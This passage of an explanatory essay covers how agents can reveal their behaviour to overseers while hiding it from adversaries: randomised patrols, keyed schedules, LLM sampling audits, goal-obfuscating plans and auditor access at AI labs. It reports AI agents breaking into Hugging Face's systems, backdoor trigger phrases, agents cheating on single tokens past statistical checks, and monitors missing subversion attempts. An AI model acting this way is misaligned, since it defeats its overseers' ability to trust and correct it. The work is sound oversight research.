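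Officers can override the program, for instance when they have intelligence about a particular road. If they forbid a checkpoint at C in the example, the program always chooses A and B, and anyone who knows about the ban can predict the next action. ARMOR warns officers when an override conflicts sharply with the computed probabilities. Taylor and colleagues report that, in practice, officers have not chosen to change its schedules.

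Television stations, newspapers and *Newsweek* covered ARMOR. Taylor and colleagues argue that the coverage did no harm, because the policy was calculated for an attacker who has already studied it, and that visibility helps deter attacks. The police still kept some of the model's inputs secret, including the number of attacker types.

The evidence that ARMOR works is mixed in quality. Three dog teams on an ARMOR schedule scored better under the model than six that the police assigned to terminals with equal probability (1.37 against −1.47 on one Friday). But that scoring assumes attackers behave as the model predicts. A laboratory test relaxed this assumption by paying people to attack a simulated terminal in a game about pirates guarding treasure. ARMOR's schedules beat equal probabilities in every condition, which ranged from showing attackers nothing of the defence to showing them its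 exact probabilities.

ARMOR's field record is harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests, but there is no comparable count under the old schedule, and nobody can count the attacks that ARMOR deterred. The payoffs are also experts' estimates, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that errors could change the schedule in arbitrary ways. But in one check, multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four left the schedule almost unchanged.

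An auditor would find it difficult to check the probabilities from the schedule alone. In a two-week sample that Pita and colleagues published, the police never used one of the five checkpoints in the first week and used it for about 14% of placements in the second. An auditor who saw only the first week might conclude that the police had abandoned that checkpoint. To check the policy, the auditor would need the computed probabilities and the software that makes the draw.

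### Properties that an opponent can use

Some properties reveal the next action, even though a property specifies less than a list of actions does. Suppose an overseer requires a guard to visit each of two sites at least once every three nights. After the guard spends two nights in a row at site A, anyone who knows the rule knows that the guard will be at B on the third. ARMOR has a similar option, which guarantees at least one checkpoint in a chosen set of time slots. If an attacker knows about the guarantee and every slot but the last has passed without a checkpoint, he knows there will be one in the last.

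A seller can profit from knowing an agent's price cap, even though the cap doesn't reveal the agent's next offer. For example, suppose an agent may pay up to $100 for a part that is worth $100 to its principal. The part costs the seller $60, so a sale creates a gain of $40 for the two sides to divide. The seller makes one offer, which the agent accepts or refuses.

If the seller knows only that buyers' caps are spread evenly between $60 and $100, its best price is $80. A price *p* earns the seller *p* − 60 if the buyer accepts, and the buyer accepts with probability (100 − *p*)/40, so expected profit is highest at $80. The agent accepts that price, and its principal keeps $20 of the gain. If the seller knows that the agent's cap is $100, it asks for $100 and takes the whole $40. Disclosing the cap therefore costs the principal $20, even though the agent obeys its limit in both cases.

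The damage depends on who makes the offers. If the agent made the only offer and knew the seller's cost, it could offer just over $60, and knowing the cap wouldn't help the seller.

Publishing a cap can even be profitable if the principal sets it well below the part's value. If the seller knows the agent cannot pay more than $65, its best option is to ask for $65, because a $5 profit is better than none. The principal keeps $35. This is the same kind of commitment as the supplier's, and it can fail for the same reasons. The seller has to believe that the principal won't raise the cap after a refusal, and the principal has to know the seller's cost. If the part really costs $70 to make, there is no sale, and the principal loses a deal worth up to $30 to it. A seller with other customers may also prefer to wait for one of them.

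An auditor needs to know the agent's actual budget to check that the agent stays within it, while the seller only needs to know that the agent has a limit approved by its principal.

### Cars that always give way

Unlike a buyer with a price cap, a carmaker can't keep its car's behaviour towards pedestrians secret, because anyone on the pavement can watch it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to model what happens once pedestrians know that self-driving cars will stop. It treats crossing in front of a car as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but a collision is far worse than waiting. Because the cars avoid risk by design, the model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity", as a summary from UC Santa Cruz, then Millard-Ball's university, put it. The cars would then be slow in city traffic,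 and fewer people might want them.

Pedestrians can exploit a car's tendency to stop only if it is almost certain to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stepping out in front of a car that stops is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and being hit is worth −1,000. If the car stops with probability *q*, stepping out is worth *q* − 1,000(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above about 99.9%. A pedestrian therefore gains by stepping out in front of a car that always stops, but not in front of a driver who stops 99% of the time.

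Randomising protects the airport but cannot help with self-driving cars. In this example, a car that failed to stop once in 500 encounters would make pedestrians wait, but no regulator should license it. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, published in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for crashes involving their vehicles, which gives them a strong reason of their own to build cars that stop.

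The argument also assumes that pedestrians can recognise a self-driving car, a condition that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* draws from Millard-Ball's paper. As long as they can't, the risk of meeting a human driver deters them from stepping in front of self-driving cars too. If one car in ten has a human driver who fails to stop 5% of the time, a pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart has a 0.5% chance of being hit when stepping out, so waiting is still the best choice.

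People now know Waymo's robotaxis well enough to exploit them. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a driver who goes out of turn at stop signs because she knows the Waymo will wait. A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that a robotaxi "keeps letting others go", and the study found that this caution lets other vehicles cut in.

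Some people have exploited the way driverless cars predictably stop for people nearby to harm passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and screamed at the three people inside for six minutes, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). The car would not move while he stood close to it. The passengers called Waymo's support line, but staff did not take control of the car, and it drove off only when he stepped away.

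These reports confirm that people exploit the cars' caution, but they don't measure how often it happens or whether it slows traffic as much as Millard-Ball expected. Pedestrians also can't count on the cars to stop smoothly, so someone who steps out believing the car always stops may be relying on a property it doesn't have. 404 Media's *Men Harassed a Woman in a Driverless Waymo* cites NBC interviews with 30 school crossing guards in San Francisco, a quarter of whom reported a close call with a Waymo.

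Experiments with simpler games suggest that people take advantage of machines that are unconditionally kind. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants who knew they were dealing with a machine cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but less often with agents that almost always cooperated. But *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people in some countries were much less inclined to exploit a cooperative machine.

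Waymo responded by changing how its cars drive. A senior product director told The Wall Street Journal (*Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025) that the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A car can be built to avoid hitting people without also yielding to everyone who lacks the right of way. But the change also made the cars harder to predict for people who weren't trying to exploit them. One man told the newspaper he was caught off guard when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk.

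Some people would not call a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car an adversary. The passengers lose time, but Millard-Ball thinks this behaviour could encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, which a city might welcome.

### Finding the opponent's best response

Before publishing a property, the designer should work out what each kind of opponent would do without that information, what its best response would be with it, and how much the principal or the public would lose from the change. The table applies this analysis to a company's purchasing and sales agents.

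| Candidate property | Best response once known | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves every order above $10,000 | Split a large order into small ones | Apply the limit to each customer's monthly total |
| The agent must close the deal by Friday | Stall until Friday afternoon | Give the deadline only to overseers |
| The agent checks one invoice in ten, at random | Overcharge, if the penalty is small enough | Check more often, then publish the rate |
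| The agent never uses a customer's ethnicity | Carry on as before | Publish it |

Publishing the invoice rule can help or harm, depending on how often the agent checks invoices. Suppose a supplier can gain $50 by padding an invoice but pays a $400 penalty if the agent checks it. If the agent checks one invoice in ten, padding earns the supplier 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 400 = $5 on average, so a supplier who had been honest for fear of stricter checks would start cheating after learning the rate. If the agent checks one in five, padding loses the supplier 0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 50 = $40 on average, so publishing the rate deters suppliers who had assumed that nobody checked.

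A real opponent may not find the best response to a disclosure. If the disclosure is public, the designer should still plan for that response, because one capable opponent can find it and teach it to the others.

Properties also need to be tested together, because an opponent who knows that the agent's behaviour lies in both *P*₁ and *P*₂ can rule out everything outside their overlap. A company might reveal that its agent's price cap is between $95 and $105, and its procurement manual might require caps to be multiples of $10. Neither fact alone reveals the cap, but a seller who knows both can work out that it is $100.

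## Behaviour that only the overseer can read: shared keys and two-audience plans

The guard with two sites could safely publish its probabilities, but a principal who wanted to send a repair crew also needed to know where the guard would be that night. The guard can make its position predictable to the principal but not to outsiders by replacing its dice with a calculation that uses a secret key they share. Anyone who holds the key can repeat the calculation, while the guard's positions still look random to everyone else.

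The calculation is a pseudorandom function. It takes a secret key and an input, such as tonight's date, and returns a number that nobody without the key can tell from a random one in any practical amount of time.

### A season with a keyed guard

The scheme has four steps:

1. Key generation: the company that operates the guard draws 128 random bits, the equivalent of 128 coin flips. Call this key *K*.
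2. Commitment: the operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to *K*, a string that fixes the key without revealing it. A simple one is the output of a hash function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same output, so the operator can't swap keys later. It also publishes the rule in step 3.
3. Play: on night *t*, the guard computes *F*(*K*, *t*), a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 2/3, it covers site A, and otherwise site B.
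4. Reveal and check: after the season, the operator discloses *K*. A checker hashes it, compares the result with the commitment, recomputes every night's number and compares the positions with a log.

If the first three numbers are 0.41, 0.83 and 0.12, the guard should have been at A, then B, then A. If the log shows it at A on the second night, it broke its rule. The check is reliable only if the log is accurate, so someone other than the operator should keep the log. Legitimate exceptions, such as the overrides that Los Angeles airport police could make, will also look like violations unless officers record a reason at the time.

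The operator can still cheat before the season starts. If it wants site B unguarded on ten particular nights, it can try keys until one puts the guard at A on all ten. Each key has a 1.7% chance of working, so this takes about 58 attempts on average, and the chosen key will pass every later check. To prevent this, the overseer can announce a random string *R* after seeing the commitment, and the guard can then use *F*(*K*, *R*, *t*). The operator can't choose a key to suit a string it hasn't seen, and *R* is useless to outsiders without *K*. A commitment also can't force the operator to reveal the key, so the contract should treat a refusal as a failed check.

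A 128-bit key contains much less randomness than a long series of independent draws, and an opponent with unlimited computing power could exploit the difference. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, calculate how much the opponent could gain. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. Suppose a player uses a 128-bit key to generate its moves for 1,000 rounds. The opponent lists all 2<sup>128</sup> keys, crosses out those that would not have produced the moves so far, and bets on the move that most of the remaining keys would produce next. Every wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining keys, so the opponent can be wrong at most 128 times. Averaged over all possible keys, it gains at least 0.87 points a round.

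A computer that checked a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to go through the list. Budinich and Fortnow prove that against opponents limited to feasible computation, a short key is enough if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the negative half of this result to all repeated two-player zero-sum games, including the guard's. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can reconstruct enough of a player's limited randomness to gain an advantage. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but ordinary encryption depends on the same assumption.

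These proofs concern generators that stretch a key into one long sequence. In the 1980s, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to turn such a generator into a pseudorandom function, which lets the key holder compute the output for night 200 without computing the 199 before it. The generator must be cryptographic, because outsiders can sometimes predict a weaker generator's future outputs from its past ones.

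### Giving the overseer the key early or late

An overseer who gets the key before the season can predict every position the guard will take, while one who gets it afterwards can only verify that the guard kept to its rule. That is enough for an auditor but not for someone sending a repair crew. Early disclosure is riskier because a thief who copies the key adds 2/3 to the principal's average nightly loss, as any leak of the draw does.

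Key rotation limits this damage by replacing the key at fixed intervals. The table assumes a season of 360 nights and a thief who copies the overseer's key once, on the first day.

| What the overseer receives | What it can do | Extra loss from the theft |
|---|---|---|
| The season's key in advance | Predict all 360 nights | 240 |
| A new key every 30 nights | Predict the current 30 nights | 20 |
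| A new key every afternoon | Predict tonight | 2/3 |
| The season's key afterwards | Verify all 360 nights | 0 |

Rotating the keys doesn't help against a thief who can read the overseer's mail all season, because the new keys arrive there too. The thief could also steal the keys from the operator, which has them in every case.

If the operator changes keys every month, June's key must not reveal July's. The operator can ensure this by making the keys in reverse order. It picks December's key at random, hashes it to get November's, hashes November's to get October's, and so on back to January's. It then publishes the hash of January's key as a commitment to all twelve. Once the operator reveals a key, anyone can check it by hashing it repeatedly until they reach the published value. Someone with June's key can compute May's, which is out of date, but would have to reverse the hash to get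 July's. Anyone with December's key can compute all the others, so the operator should keep it offline.

Revealing old keys can also expose a policy that the operator wants to keep secret. Suppose the two-thirds rule isn't public. An outsider who watches for 100 nights can estimate the probability only to within about 5 percentage points. With the key, the outsider also learns each night's number. If the guard was at A when the number was 0.66 and at B when it was 0.68, the cut-off must lie between those two numbers. An operator with a secret policy should therefore reveal its old keys only to an auditor.

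### Why language-model agents are harder

The guard's policy is a single number, so an overseer with the key can work out everything else. In an agent built on a language model, the next action depends on more than the key. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and a sampling program adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. Suppose "accept" scores 2.0 and "refuse" scores 1.5, and the key produces the random numbers 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the agent refuses.

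An overseer needs the scores as well as the key to recompute that choice. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a checker needs the model and its weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings, the input, and the seed for the random numbers. The developer can commit to the weights and the key in advance, but nobody can supply an input that doesn't exist yet. For example, a principal with the key can compute a bargaining agent's opening offer, but not its answer to a message the seller hasn't sent.

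The key also hides only the random part of the agent's behaviour. If the model gives "accept" a 99% probability, an outsider with a copy of the model and its instructions can almost always predict the decision without the key.

Even an overseer who has everything on the list may not reproduce the agent's exact words, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, adding 10<sup>20</sup> to 0.1 and then subtracting it gives 0 instead of 0.1 on an ordinary computer. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, identical requests get different answers mainly because servers process requests in batches. The batch size affects the order of additions, and the resulting tiny differences sometimes change which token has the highest total. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 identical requests produced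 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its top-scoring token.

Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects them, and all 1,000 outputs were then identical, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's forum. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models. In a test by its own developers, *EigenAI* (2026) got exact matches across 10,000 runs on two machines with the same kind of chip, but slightly different scores on an older chip. The overseer may therefore need the same kind of chip as the agent. Reproducibility also reduces speed, and Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that rewritten operations slow every request, including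 those that nobody will ever check.

An overseer who only wants to verify past behaviour can tolerate some rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues feed the agent's finished output into a trusted copy of the model and compare each token with the one the copy would have picked using the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match. They could detect a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens on two of the three models they tested, so the reveal step can work for language models too.

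Forecasting is harder because one different token changes the text that all later tokens depend on. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, a 100-token reply would match in full only 13% of the time. Some mismatches would change only the wording, but others could change the decision.

A statistical check can also miss a rare deviation. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues made the sampler choose at random between the top two candidates for 1% of tokens, ignoring their scores. On their largest model, when they allowed for different chips, their standard measure couldn't distinguish this from ordinary rounding differences, but a measure that gave more weight to large discrepancies could. An agent that cheated on a single word, such as "accept", might still go undetected.

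A designer can avoid much of this trouble by moving the important random draw out of the language model. The model could assign probabilities to accepting and refusing, rounded to the nearest 5%, and a small separate program could use the key to choose between them. If the log records the probabilities, an auditor can check the draw exactly without reproducing the model's reasoning. The key should stay in the separate program, because a counterpart might persuade the model to repeat anything in its instructions.

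### Legible, predictable and obfuscated behaviour

Some overseers have no key and learn about the agent by watching it. Researchers in robotics and planning have studied what observers can infer from an agent's behaviour, but they used terms such as "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" inconsistently. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) proposed defining behaviour as legible if it helps an observer work out the agent's goal, and as predictable if few plans for reaching the goal remain possible once the observer knows it. An agent can obfuscate its goal, its plan or both by acting in ways that fit more of the possible goals or plans.

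A principal often wants behaviour that is legible but not predictable, like that of a cash van that has a bank's name on its side and takes a different route each day. The bank can see that the money is on its way, but a robber doesn't know which street to block.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an agent's behaviour explicable if it matches what the observer expects given the agent's goal. If a van has three equally quick routes to the bank, each is explicable, but the van isn't predictable until it commits to one. Deception can go further than obfuscation by making a false goal look more likely than the true one.

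### Planning for two observers at once

An agent can sometimes choose actions that make its goal clear to a friend but hide it from an adversary who is also watching. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, give the example of a truck that will deliver two of four packages, so there are six possible pairs. Two of the packages are at factory A and two at factory B. The friend has a barcode database that reveals which factory each package came from, while the adversary can't tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friend. If it takes both from A, the friend knows exactly which pair it has. In both cases, all six pairs remain possible for the adversary.

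Each observer keeps a set of situations that could be true. After every action, it gets a report from its own sensors and updates the set to include only situations that some action could have produced along with that report. The agent looks for a plan that reaches its real goal while leaving the adversary with at least *k* candidate goals and the friend with at most *j*. If all the goals were equally likely at the start and both observers reason perfectly from their reports, the adversary can identify the real one with probability at most 1/*k*, and the friend with probability at least 1/*j*.

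A grid example illustrates the effect, using the sensors from one of Kulkarni and colleagues' (2019) tests. The adversary learns only whether each move was vertical or horizontal. The friend learns only whether it was "north or east" or "south or west". Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0), which both observers know, and its goal is one of the four diagonal neighbours. The real goal is (1, 1), to the north-east.

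| Move | Adversary's report | Positions possible for the adversary | Friend's report | Positions possible for the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Vertical | (0, 1), (0, −1) | North or east | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| East | Horizontal | (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | North or east | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) |

The adversary still considers all four goals possible, but the friend knows the goal is (1, 1), since its other two positions aren't goals. The plan therefore achieves *k* = 4 and *j* = 1.

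It doesn't work as well if the real goal is (1, −1), to the south-east. Moving east and then south gives the friend the reports "north or east" and "south or west", which fit the north-west goal equally well. A longer route wouldn't help, because swapping north with east and south with west in any route to one goal gives a route to the other with the same reports.

On larger problems, a program has to search for the plan, adding one action at a time. With each partial plan, it stores the agent's true state and both observers' sets. It first extends partial plans that bring the agent closer to its goal, make decoy goals easier to reach from the adversary's set, and keep unwanted goals far from the friend's set. It stops when the agent has reached its goal and both limits hold. To save time, it at first treats partial plans as duplicates if small samples of their sets match, and compares larger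 samples only if it finds no plan. Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) also formulate the task as an integer program, whose solution is the best plan of a given length.

They score a plan by its goal difference, which is the adversary's number of possible goals minus the friend's, divided by one less than the total number of goals. A perfect score is 1. They tested the methods on six kinds of planning problem, with 30 examples of each. The integer program scored higher than the search on the three simplest kinds but couldn't run on the other three. On those, the search averaged 0.26 for stacking blocks and 0.24 and 0.36 for two kinds of delivery problem, and it ran out of time after 20 minutes on seven of the 90 examples.

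These scores are better than those of planners that considered only one audience, but they are modest. With five candidate goals, a score of 0.25 means that the adversary had only one more possible goal than the friend. The settings were lenient, since *k* and *j* were both 3 and a plan could qualify even if both observers had the same number of possible goals. Both observers were software, so the tests don't measure how well people would read the signals.

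Hiding a goal can also make the agent less efficient. In an earlier paper, *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) consider planning for one observer at a time. They describe a block-stacking task that normally takes six moves but takes 12 if three goals must remain possible from the observer's point of view. They also prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

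In the same paper, a robot adds sugar to a cup while a person watches. To reveal the ingredient, the robot asks the person to pass the labelled sugar. To hide it, the robot distracts the person by asking them to stir, then takes sugar from an unlabelled container that could also hold salt. Hiding a recipe from a competitor may be legitimate, but a robot could use the same trick on the household it works for.

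### What keeps the two observers apart

If the friend and the adversary have the same sensors and the same prior knowledge, they learn the same thing from every plan. The agent also has to know what each of them can see. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the research they surveyed assumed passive observers, whereas a real adversary could move to higher ground for a better view.

An adversary who intercepts the friend's reports may learn more than the friend. On the grid, a move reported as both "vertical" and "north or east" can only be north, and the two reports together identify every move. The friend's sensor or barcode database is therefore as sensitive as a secret key. It is also harder to replace, because an operator can issue a new key in seconds but needs much longer to relabel every package in a warehouse.

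The adversary might also have a copy of the planner. Suppose the planner goes north then east to reach the north-east goal, but east then south to reach the south-east one. An adversary who knows this and sees a vertical move followed by a horizontal one can rule out the south-east goal, so the 1/*k* guarantee fails. Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that their method assumes the adversary has no access to the planning process, and suggest adding random noise to the planner's choices. If the noise came from a keyed function, an overseer with the key could still reproduce the plan. But an adversary could run the planner many times for each goal and learn which goals tend to produce the reports it saw.

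Chakraborti and colleagues describe a stronger defence, called a secure plan, in which the adversary gets the same reports whichever possible goal is real. On the grid, the agent can achieve this by always making its vertical move first. The agent can publish this rule, because the adversary sees "vertical, horizontal" for all four goals even if it knows the rule. The friend can use the rule to identify all four goals, including the two it confused before, because its first report now distinguishes north from south and its second distinguishes east from west.

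## Giving auditors privileged access

A shared key lets an overseer reproduce an agent's random choices, but it won't uncover a fault that nobody thought to look for. An auditor may want to know whether a bargaining agent will give in when someone types a particular phrase, or whether its developer accidentally rewarded it for colluding with rivals. To find out, the auditor needs more access than customers and competitors have. The auditor could also leak or misuse anything extra it is given.

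### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the agent responds to inputs the auditor chooses | Behaviour that a rival could study or practise against |
| Probabilities | How likely an answer is, even if the agent rarely gives it | A precise picture of the policy, and clues to the model's size |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Whether the model has abilities it normally refuses to use | A version of the model without its safeguards |
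| Internals | Which inputs cause a failure, and sometimes why | The weights, if the auditor can copy them |
| Training data | Whether the model learned from biased or improper material | Trade secrets and personal data |
| Documents and code | What the developer tested, found and changed | Methods, and weaknesses nobody has fixed |
| Staff | What the records leave out | Potentially anything the staff know |

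Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries, which most outside audits of leading AI systems relied on at the time. Their main objection is that nobody can test more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose an employee has secretly trained an agent to accept any price when it receives a certain four-word phrase. If each word could be any of 10,000, there are 10<sup>16</sup> possible phrases, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need over 300 years to test them all.

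An auditor with access to the internals can compute gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input would raise the probability of a bad answer, and follow them towards the phrase. This fails if phrases similar to the right one don't make the bad answer more likely, but Casper and colleagues conclude that such methods find unusual failures more reliably than queries do.

Access to token probabilities helps auditors detect rare behaviour. Suppose an agent reveals its price limit in one out of every 10,000 replies to a certain message. An auditor who sends the message 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to send it about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of catching at least one leak. An auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate the likelihood of a revealing reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the agent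 to produce it. The auditor still has to think of the message and of the different ways the agent could word the leak.

Fine-tuning reveals a model's hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safeguards. An auditor who repeats this training learns what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but must then keep a dangerous model secure.

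A developer who knows the test questions can also train a model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't solve this, because its explanations often don't match the process that produced the decisions. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to also see "outside-the-box" information, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests.

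Google took the opposite view when it lobbied on the draft EU AI Act in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. An auditor who can only query a system can't tell a flaw that no input can trigger, which may never harm a customer, from one whose trigger the tests missed.

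### Model access, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the work. All three matter. For example, an auditor who has the model's weights for three days may learn less than one who can only query it for a month. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

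From published evaluation reports, existing standards and discussions with experts, Charnock and colleagues derive three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | A limited view inside, such as probabilities | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
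| AL3 | Full access, including internals and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

The middle level can expose more than a developer intends. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from its probabilities. Suppose a model represents each text internally as 4,000 numbers, then multiplies them by a fixed table to get scores for 100,000 possible next tokens. Every list of scores is a combination of the table's 4,000 columns. An evaluator who collects the lists for 5,000 different texts and counts how many are linearly independent will get about 4,000, the model's internal width. The developer can make this harder by returning only the highest few probabilities.

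Developers can limit the other risks too. An interface can let auditors analyze the weights without copying them, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, activity logs, document rooms on the company's premises and non-disclosure agreements. They think these measures can probably contain the risks because other industries already use them, but a company still has to find staff to run them.

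The three levels mainly reflect how much of the model an auditor could steal or reconstruct. But if a bargaining agent already has its principal's instructions, query access alone can be very dangerous, because an auditor could use it to rehearse the negotiation. An auditor testing such an agent should usually get a copy with invented instructions.

### The pledges of employee-level access

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff run agents. Apollo had an interest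 in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and said they would have "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, recommended that the evaluators' work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The work should cover how developers monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

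On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first agreement of this kind with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks.

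Withholding the model's architecture from METR is a plausible example of selective transparency. A competitor could use an architecture diagram to build a better model, while METR can answer many questions about the model's behaviour without one. But an evaluator might need the architecture to determine whether a monitoring tool captures all of the model's reasoning, and without it would have to report that it couldn't check.

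OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. It is based on reports of the companies' announcements by CNA, ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*) and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Developer and evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Like an employee's, with three exclusions | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
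| Anthropic, SecureBio | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited to the task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models subvert their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI, METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
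| OpenAI, Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and staff, for six weeks | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Analyse model internals to find faults during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, so transcripts from a training run can show what the model learned to do for reward. A second METR assessment at OpenAI, which examined the company's monitoring, still depended on agreement about what the assessment would cover.

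Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic shares everything except a short list of exclusions, while OpenAI's agreements cover only material that both sides have selected. OpenAI's approach exposes less and suits an auditor with a well-defined question, but it is a poor way to look for unknown problems because the people choosing the material have to guess where those problems are.

For example, one of the four claims Apollo is to check is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. In the first stage, OpenAI gives Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. The flagged cases would not include any attempt the monitors missed, so Apollo would need a sample of the unflagged records to support the claim.

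### Objections to OpenAI's terms, and its reply

Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

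That rule could defeat one of the main purposes of talking to staff, because an employee who has noticed a hidden problem is unlikely to mention it if the company learns of the conversation first. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the terms were a retreat from the September pledge.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would expose intellectual property. These exceptions could cover much of what an evaluator might ask for. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be harsh, but the terms described in the article come from Apollo's own announcement.

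OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. A developer also has good reasons not to give dozens of newcomers access to everything at once, since its internal messages contain security details and personal matters as well as evidence about safety. Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall well short of the pledge, but he still considers the four organisations good choices and the investigations valuable.

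Even with more access, evaluators might still be unable to examine everything. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so many transcripts that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly criticised Anthropic's agreement, arguing that six people with an employee's access would face the same volume of documents that an employee can access, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

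### Who controls the published findings

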